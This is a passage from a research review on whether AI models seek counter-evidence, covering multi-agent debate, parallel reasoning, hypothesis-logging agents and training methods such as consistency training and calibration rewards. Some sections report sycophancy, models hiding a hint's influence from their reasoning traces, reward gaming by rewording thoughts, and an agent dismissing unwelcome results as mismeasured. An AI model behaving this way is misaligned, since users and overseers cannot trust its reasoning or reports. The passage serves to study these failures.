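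Criticism led defenders to abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. Fang and colleagues told the defenders to hold their positions on a set of true-or-false claims. After one exchange, more than 34% of those defending the wrong answer had abandoned it anyway. The rate was only about 10 percentage points lower for those defending the right answer. When neither side changed its position, the judge picked the right answer twice as often as the wrong one.

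### Debate between copies of a model

In most debates between models, the models aren't assigned sides. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the standard form, in which several copies of a model answer a question independently, then each reads all the answers and revises its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the final answer. A simpler method skips the debate and takes a majority vote on the first answers.

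*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two theories about when extra rounds of debate help. Hu and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which debate beats voting. Choi and colleagues (2025) model each agent as counting its neighbours' answers and using the counts to update its belief. In their model, an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round, which is the martingale property again.

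A simplified case shows why that could make debate pointless. Suppose two of three agents are right, and in each round every agent copies the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group, possibly itself. The expected number of right agents stays at two. Eventually all three agree, with a two-thirds chance of agreeing on the right answer, whereas a vote at the start would certainly have been right. If only one agent is right at the start, debate has a one-third chance of reaching the right answer, and a vote has none. Unless the arguments favour the truth, debate produces agreement without making the agents more accurate on average.

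*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral et al., 2026), the most recent large test, ran debates between three copies of the same model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B). In the control condition, called reflection, agents reconsidered their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's. For Qwen and Gemma, debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate after three rounds than a vote on the first answers. For Llama, the gain was 0.5 points, within the margin of error.

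All three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. This matters most to someone who treats agreement as confirmation. Batra and colleagues estimate how many independent voters a group of three is worth:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ measures how closely the agents' successes and failures coincide. Three agents are worth three voters if their results are independent (ρ = 0) and one voter if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). After twelve rounds of debate on questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection.

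The researchers also tested whether an agent's own reasoning caused it to change its answer. After an agent read the others' messages, they made it answer before it could write any reasoning. Among agents that went on to switch, this forced answer already matched the new one in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. For agents that switched during reflection, the figure was 13% to 35%. In many debates, the agent already leaned towards its new answer before it began to explain the change.

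On questions about values, 66% to 70% of the influence of another agent's message came from its reasoning rather than its stated conclusion, so the agents weren't simply copying the answer. The messages can affect how an agent weighs the options, even when the text it writes afterwards has little effect on its answer.

### Debate between different models

Copies of one model tend to have the same knowledge and make the same mistakes, so they may gain little from one another. Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, tested this idea using Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning. According to this theory, people reason best in groups, where confirmation bias helps divide the work because each person argues for one view and others look for its flaws. Pecher cites research in which about 90% of individuals failed a logic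 puzzle by Wason, but 70% to 80% of small groups solved it if at least one member had the right insight.

Pecher had four models, with 3 billion to 675 billion parameters, answer 100 questions about common misconceptions. In each of four rounds, every model criticised the others' answers and then revised its own. Pecher told the critics to point out errors without first saying whether they agreed. The models' scores rose and moved closer together.

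The control conditions suggest that the gain came from relevant criticism by models that differed from one another. When the critics supplied irrelevant text, the larger models barely changed and the smaller ones got worse. When each model revised its answers alone, scores stayed almost constant. Pecher's debates among four copies of the same model produced no improvement at any of three model sizes.

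Debate did not help every participant. For ten of the questions, Pecher read the logs and compared each model's answers in debate with its answers when revising alone. Over four rounds, the three smaller models were right 21 more times in debate, while the largest was right seven fewer times. The sample is small, with 40 answers per model, but the results fit Pecher's observation that models that started with the right answer often switched to a wrong one when the majority was wrong. In a few runs, one model persuaded the whole group that another participant was a copy of itself, which was false according to the log.

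Pecher found that answers were right about 90% of the time after criticism that supported the correct answer, and 53% of the time after criticism that did not. Some of that gap must come from differences in question difficulty, because easier questions lead to both better criticism and better answers. Individual models' scores can also rise because weak models copy a strong one, which would not help a user who could have asked the strong model directly.

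### Sampling independent lines of reasoning

Another approach is to keep the lines of reasoning separate, so that no early mistake can influence all of them. Wen, Su and colleagues (*ParaThinker*, 2025) argue that a model's first steps can lock it into a bad line of reasoning, which they call "Tunnel Vision". To test this, they took a small reasoning model's wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems and had the model continue from the first 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens. The longer the flawed opening, the less often the model reached the right answer.

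This is good evidence that an opening affects what follows, but not that the first few tokens are decisive. A longer opening from a wrong solution is also more likely to contain the actual mistake. If the model went wrong at token 1,200, only the longest opening would include the error.

Wen and colleagues propose ParaThinker, which trains a model to write several lines of reasoning in parallel, each starting with a different marker and written without access to the others. The model then reads all of them and writes one answer. With eight lines, average accuracy on mathematics problems rose by 12.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with a single line of reasoning. The gains over majority voting were smaller, at 4.3% and 2.0%.

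Sampling several lines of reasoning separately from the same model avoids the pressure to agree that can arise in a debate. But nothing requires any of them to include arguments against the answer the model favours. Because they all come from the same model, this method helps more with accidental mistakes than with a bias that affects every sample.

Voting shows the limit clearly. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is wrong with probability 0.6. A majority of nine samples is wrong whenever at least five are wrong:

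P(majority wrong) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ, for k = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.73

Majority voting amplifies whichever answer the model already leans towards. If each independent sample is wrong with probability 0.6, a majority of nine is wrong about 73% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85%. If each sample is wrong with probability 0.4, a majority of nine is wrong only 27% of the time.

Voting works better if the wrong samples disagree with one another. If the right answer gets 40% of samples and three wrong answers get 20% each, the right answer will usually win a large enough vote. But in Shen and Yao's experiments, when the most common answer was wrong, the wrong samples tended to converge on it.

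Sometimes the search produces the right answer, but it is outvoted. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined 1,754 debates among three agents, in which a majority vote was right 74.3% of the time. A perfect judge that recognised every case where the minority was right would have raised that to 84.3%. Those cases needed a way to weigh the right answer against a more popular one. ParaThinker's final step could in principle do this, since it reads the reasoning instead of counting answers.

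### Making an agent record its beliefs

An agent that runs experiments can also lose track of what its results imply. Ríos-García and colleagues found that scientific agents often left evidence unused, but it was hard to tell from a trace whether an agent's confidence had changed. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, address this with software called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. It requires an agent to register each hypothesis with a probability, and enforces several rules:

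- The agent can change a probability only by attaching a piece of evidence.
- For calculations and analyses, the agent must certify that the result is trustworthy before the probability can move.
- It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below.
- The log keeps every entry, so the agent can't erase an earlier belief.

The method was tested on questions about which crystal structures a simulation model favours in different families of compounds, and why. In one run, an agent based on GPT-5.5 gave a hypothesis a probability of 0.35, then lowered it to 0.16 after a test and marked the hypothesis as refuted. The odds fell from 0.54 to 0.19, so the agent treated the result as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. Because the agent stated its probabilities, readers can judge whether the test justified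 a change of that size.

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared three runs with the protocol to three runs of an ordinary planning agent that used the same model and scientific tools. The ordinary agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates. With the protocol, the agent regularly moved from tests to evidence to revised beliefs. Part of this difference comes from how updates were counted, because each use of the protocol's evidence tool that changed a probability counted as an update, and the ordinary agent had no such tool. The comparison also did not measure whether the protocol led to correct conclusions more often.

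The protocol shows how the agent weighs evidence but doesn't ensure that it does so fairly. The agent chooses the tests, decides which results are trustworthy and sets the new probability itself. It could therefore accept a welcome result and reject an unwelcome one as badly measured, just as Claude Sonnet 4.5 blamed its simulation when the hydrogen count didn't match. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing this self-assessment with automatic checks or a separate agent that reviews the evidence.

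One possible warning sign already in the records is that every hypothesis that started above 0.7 finished as supported and none ended below 0.5, although evidence reversed several of the agent's other beliefs. Many of these hypotheses built on earlier ones that had passed tests, so the high confidence may have been justified. But if ten independent hypotheses each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 11%. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured severely enough.

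The benefit also depends on the model. On one task, GPT-5.5 registered an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and resolved all of them. GPT-5.4-mini registered 6.7 and left 36% of them open. GPT-4.1 registered four, and in one of its three runs it ran calculations but never linked the results to a hypothesis.

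## How training changes the search for counter-evidence

Debate and repeated sampling multiply the compute needed for every answer. Training could instead make a model look for counter-evidence by default. Whether it does depends on which reasoning traces the training makes more likely.

### What a reward for correct answers pays for

Because reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards only correctness, a check pays off only if it makes the final answer right more often. Suppose a model's first answers are right 90% of the time. Its check catches 30% of the wrong ones and fixes half of those, but it also spoils 1% of the right ones:

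gain = 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 − 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.015 − 0.009 = 0.006

Checking raises accuracy from 90% to 90.6%. If only half of the first answers are right, the same check corrects 7.5% of all answers and spoils 0.5%, a gain of 7 percentage points, which is nearly twelve times as large. If more than about 94% of first answers are right, checking lowers accuracy, and training would discourage it.

A small gain is also hard to distinguish from luck. Detecting an improvement of 0.6 percentage points with reasonable confidence would require about 20,000 attempts with the check and 20,000 without it, while an improvement of 7 points would require about 400 of each. So the incentive to check shrinks as first answers improve.

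The method scores each attempt at a question against the group's average, so it learns nothing when all the attempts in a group are right or all are wrong. Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *FALCA* that this happened in about 66% of the groups when they trained search agents.

A question such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre has no answer key, so this method can't score responses to it. Developers can have people or another model grade the responses instead, but a grader that prefers agreeable or confident answers would encourage motivated reasoning. Otherwise, developers have to hope that habits learned on mathematics carry over to such questions.

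### Habits that training can strengthen

Training can reward a check only if the model sometimes writes one. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by comparing two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started with similarly low scores, but after identical reinforcement learning Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

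Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results (verification) and abandoned failed approaches (backtracking) more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits caused the difference between the models, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on solutions that contained them and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen's original performance. When the fine-tuning examples instead contained empty reasoning or placeholder text of the same length, Llama scored only 30% to 35%. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, so Llama had gained from the habits rather than from seeing correct solutions.

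When the examples contained four of the habits, the reinforcement learning also increased how often the model verified and backtracked, but reduced how often it set subgoals and worked backwards from the target.

Countdown is close to an ideal task for learning to check answers. First attempts usually miss the target, and one line of arithmetic is enough to show this, so checking catches almost every error and almost never rejects a correct answer. Looking for evidence against a plausible answer is much harder. Written checks are also an imperfect measure of how much a model checks. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

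### Disagreement inside a trace

Rewarding correct answers can also make a trace more argumentative. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models do well partly because their traces resemble a discussion among people with different views. They collected traces on 8,262 problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro count four conversational behaviours in each trace. One, "conflict of perspectives", covers disagreement, correction or tension, as in "Wait, that can't be right". Gemini's counts of conflict agreed well with a human rater's.

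With problem and trace length held constant, QwQ-32B's traces were 29 percentage points more likely to contain conflict than those of its non-reasoning counterpart. For DeepSeek-R1, the main results report increases only in the other three behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, and reconciling views. A statistical model linked the four behaviours, along with emotional roles such as agreeing and disagreeing, to the reasoning models' higher accuracy. This analysis does not separate the effect of conflict from that of the other behaviours, and reasoning training could have produced both the behaviours and the higher accuracy.

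Kim and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly with a steering experiment. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features, to find one that responds to words such as "Oh!" in conversation. Strengthening this feature in a distilled 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy on Countdown from 27.1% to 54.8%, increased conflict, and added about six verifications per trace. But strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a non-conversational one. Most of the large gain therefore seems to come from something particular to the "Oh!" feature, not from conversational features in general.

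The researchers also trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and formatting. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and conflict became more frequent although nothing rewarded it directly. They then tested whether fine-tuning on dialogues before reinforcement learning would help, training one copy of the model on solutions written as dialogues and another on single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version was right about 38% of the time and the single-voice version 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the dialogue version reached 40% after 150 steps and the single-voice version about 18%. Qwen without any preliminary fine-tuning eventually caught up with its dialogue version, so for that model the dialogues mainly made learning faster.

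These findings can be consistent with Kang and colleagues' result that over 90% of reflections confirm the answer already given, because that figure covers only the text after the first candidate answer. Kim and colleagues counted disagreement anywhere in the trace, whether or not it changed anything. For example, a model counting the binary digits of hexadecimal 66666 might write "wait, the leading zero doesn't count" before giving any answer, then answer 19 and confirm it twice. That trace contains a conflict, even though every reflection after the first answer confirms it.

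The two results are consistent if much of the useful disagreement happens before the first answer. That would also help explain why, in Kang and colleagues' comparison, reinforcement learning improved first answers far more than it improved later corrections.

### From exploring to checking

In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed a change in when a model considers alternatives. They taught Qwen3-4B-Base to pause while reasoning, follow several separate paths, summarise them and continue. After fine-tuning on easy problems and reinforcement learning on harder ones, the model averaged 48.9% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

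As training went on, the parallel paths appeared later and later in the response. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from exploration to verification. A weak model needs several paths to find any solution, but for a stronger model, early exploration can introduce errors into a solution that would have been right. The stronger model therefore does better to solve the problem along one path and check the result along others.

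The measurements show the change in position, but the only evidence for a change in purpose is two example traces. Late paths could be real checks, or they could repeat an answer the model would have given anyway. Counting how often they overturn a wrong answer would distinguish the two.

Zheng and colleagues also compared three rewards, using a version of the model in which the paths could not read one another.

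| Reward | Responses with parallel paths | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 13.6% | 17.7% | 18.3% | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| Using parallel paths | 80.3% | 17.7% | 15.2% | 59.4% | 81.7% |
| Alternating between the two | 63.0% | 19.0% | 16.3% | 67.5% | 84.5% |

Directly rewarding parallel reasoning paths made them common but did not improve the answers. A reward for visible disagreement could fail in the same way, since a model needs only a few tokens to write "wait, that can't be right."

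The extra exploration may still have helped, even if used only temporarily. In another run, the researchers used the alternating reward for 200 steps and then rewarded only correct answers. Parallel paths became less common, but accuracy on AIME 2025 kept rising and peaked at 25.6%. That figure probably overstates the lasting benefit, because it is the highest point on a fluctuating curve and the test has only 30 problems.

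### Paying a search agent for evidence

An agent can find the right document and still give a wrong answer, in which case a reward for the final answer gives the search no credit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, reward the search separately. During training, they show a frozen copy of the model only the question and the documents found so far, and measure how likely it considers the reference answer:

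Φ(D) = (1/L) × Σ log P(next token of the reference answer, given the question, documents D and the answer's earlier tokens)

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer. In the version that worked best overall, the credit for a search is:

credit = (Φ after the last search − Φ before this search) / 6

The 6 is a scaling constant. The method compares this credit with the credit for other attempts at the same question and adds a small part of the result to the usual score. A search that returns only documents the agent has already seen can't earn a positive bonus.

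The agents could search three times. The method raised the average share of exactly correct answers across seven question sets from 37.2% with outcome rewards alone to 38.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 37.8% to 42.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, it also gave a signal in 97.8% of the groups in which every attempt had failed.

Whether this rewards counter-evidence depends on which answer the agent favours. Suppose the question is who directed a festival, and the agent favours Ana but the reference answer is Ben. A document naming Ben contradicts the agent's answer and raises Φ, so finding it earns credit. If the agent already favours Ben, finding a document that names Ana lowers Φ and loses the agent credit, even though a careful researcher would want to know that the sources disagree.

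Training can also reward evidence that only rules out a wrong answer. Suppose the frozen copy gives Ana 60%, Ben, the correct answer, 20%, and a third candidate 20%. A document ruling out Ana should raise Ben to 50%, which for a one-token answer increases Φ by log 2.5, or 0.92. A document that raises Ben to 90% increases it by log 4.5, or 1.50. But the copy has to infer what ruling out Ana implies for Ben without writing any reasoning, so it may fail to make the inference.

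The method therefore rewards support for the reference answer, which is also counter-evidence whenever the agent favours a different answer. The agent may often have favoured a different answer early in training, since the smaller model initially gave exactly correct answers only 22% of the time.

One test question asked where the winner of the 2007 Ballon d'Or, a football award, was playing in 2012. An agent trained on outcomes alone found a page about the 2012 award, searched twice for Lionel Messi's club and answered Barcelona. The agent trained with evidence credit found that Kaká had won in 2007 and correctly answered Real Madrid. The smaller model repeated a query in 25% of runs with evidence credit and 42% without. The larger model repeated queries slightly more often with evidence credit, so less repetition can't explain its larger gain in accuracy.

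*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) uses a simpler reward: the change in the log of the model's probability for the correct answer after each turn. This encourages informative tests, as the earlier example from Wason's game shows. The reasoner gave "rising by two" a probability of 0.7 and "rising" 0.3, and the triple 1-5-9 showed which rule was true. The reward for that test is log₂(1/0.7) = 0.51 bits if "rising by two" is true and log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 bits if "rising" is true. Weighted by the reasoner's probabilities, the average reward is 0.88 bits, which equals the test's information value.

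An overconfident model would gain even more. If it gave "rising by two" a probability of 0.95 but was right only 70% of the time, it would estimate a gain of 0.29 bits from testing 1-5-9 but receive an average reward of 1.35 bits. Because the reward depends on the truth, it can encourage tests that would be pointless by the model's own estimate. However, the reward requires a known answer, and the measured belief depends on everything the model has written. Wang and colleagues warn that with such rewards a model can raise its score by rewording its thoughts or repeating candidate answers, so their scoring prompt leaves out the model's own text.

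### Training a model to disregard a suggested answer

Consistency training is meant to reduce one-sided reasoning caused by the prompt. In its original form, developers ask a question without a hint and save the model's reasoning. They then fine-tune the model to write the same reasoning when the prompt contains a hint, which they can do without knowing the right answer.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 this way, using only prompts in which the user suggested an answer. They then tested the trained model on that hint and eight other influences. The table shows how much each influence raised the rate of the biased response. The control is GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on its own reasoning from prompts without hints.

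| Influence | Original model | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Wrong earlier reply attributed to the model | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Example question with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two texts to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

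Training reduced the effect of the user's suggestion by 86%, and the effect of the other biases by 37% on average. It helped least when the prompt argued for a wrong answer or when the bias came only from the order of the texts. Chua and colleagues suggest that models may copy steps from a flawed argument, and that when the bias comes from order, there is no specific text the model can learn to ignore.

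Consistency training can reduce the influence of a hint, but the model's own leaning remains. If its reasoning without a hint is one-sided, the training teaches it to reproduce that reasoning. Because the suggested answers in the training data were random, the training also teaches the model to give users' opinions no weight, which would be a mistake when the user is an expert.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) later extended the approach to newer models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They made Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking turned off, less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. They also trained models to have similar activations with and without the user's wrong answer in the prompt, which reduced sycophancy by about as much.

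A model trained to reproduce a response written without a hint also learns not to mention the hint. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where adding a hint switched a model's answer to the suggested one. After standard consistency training, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B mentioned the hint substantially less often in such cases, which would make its influence harder to notice in the trace. GPT-OSS 20B also became more likely to stick to a wrong earlier reply that the researchers had attributed to it, which is similar to defending a first answer.

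Imran and colleagues propose rewarding only the rate at which the model gives the suggested answer:

reward = −(p − p₀) × (T − p)

Here p is the rate with the hint, p₀ is the rate without it, and T is 1 if this response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. The formula does not include the reasoning itself. If p is 40% and p₀ is 5%, a response giving the suggested answer scores −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response scores +0.14.

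This training made both models less likely to switch to the suggested answer on the five kinds of hint it didn't use, without significantly reducing how often they mentioned the hint. On the kind of hint used in training, GPT-OSS 20B mentioned it less often. The test questions were so hard that accuracy stayed at or below about 25%, so some of the switches probably happened by chance. Imran and colleagues also cite *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) for evidence that consistency training can make existing faults worse.

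### Rewards for honest confidence and for falsification

A reward for correct answers gives no credit for counter-evidence that ought to lower a model's confidence without changing its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward by Damani and colleagues, called RLCR, that does. The model states a confidence q with its answer and receives:

reward = C − (q − C)²

C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the Brier score. If an answer has a chance p of being right, stating a confidence of p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p².

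In the houseplant example, the starting belief that the plant gets too little water is 90%. The soil has a 15% chance of being wet, which would lower the belief to 60%, and an 85% chance of being dry, which would raise it to about 95%. The answer stays the same either way, so checking the soil doesn't increase the expected reward if only correctness is rewarded. Under RLCR, checking raises the expected reward from 0.9² = 0.81 to 0.15 × 0.6² + 0.85 × 0.953² ≈ 0.826.

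That is a small incentive to look for evidence, and a model can get much of the reward without looking. It could learn that it is right about 80% of the time on a certain type of question and report 80% confidence. The penalty also has to make honest confidence the best policy. If it were just the distance between q and C, a model that was right 70% of the time would do best by always claiming 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) criticises two recent rewards because they don't necessarily meet this requirement.

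Little published work rewards two-sided search directly. He and colleagues suggested training on the Martingale Score, but no published experiment appears to have done so. The score would be a risky reward on its own, because a model that never changed its beliefs would get zero, the best possible score. Jhaveri and colleagues used imitation rather than reward to teach models to run falsifying tests.

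FALCA comes closest to training a model to search for counter-evidence. A Searcher proposes answers, and separate copies of the model, called Falsifiers, look for evidence against each one and report whether it should be rejected. During reinforcement learning, another language model scores every turn from −1 (harmful) to 2 (critical), using criteria that include finding reliable evidence, resolving conflicts between sources and disproving an unsupported hypothesis. The full reward combines these scores with credit for reaching intermediate goals and for the final answer.

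| Version, all based on Qwen3.5-4B | Average score on five search benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no Falsifiers | 51.8 |
| Untrained, with Falsifiers | 55.5 |
| Fine-tuned only, with Falsifiers | 60.5 |
| Fine-tuned, then rewarded for final answers only | 60.1 |
| Full FALCA training | 64.7 |
| Full FALCA without Falsifiers | 52.8 |

Reinforcement learning on final answers did not improve on fine-tuning alone, while the combined reward added about 4 points. The experiment does not show how much of this gain came from rewarding falsification, because the combined reward also covered useful searches and intermediate goals.

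Without the Falsifiers, the system scored about as low as the untrained model, so the improvement depended on their reports. In one run, the Falsifiers rejected Alibaba as an answer because its listing year and details about its chief financial officer did not match the question. The Searcher then switched to VNET, the correct company. Dou and colleagues did not measure whether the Searcher's own reasoning became less one-sided.

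Other training works against extra checking. *SAAS* (2026) compares a model's attempts with and without a search tool, and penalises searches on questions the model can answer from memory. This saves time and money, but it also discourages searches for evidence against an answer the model already has.
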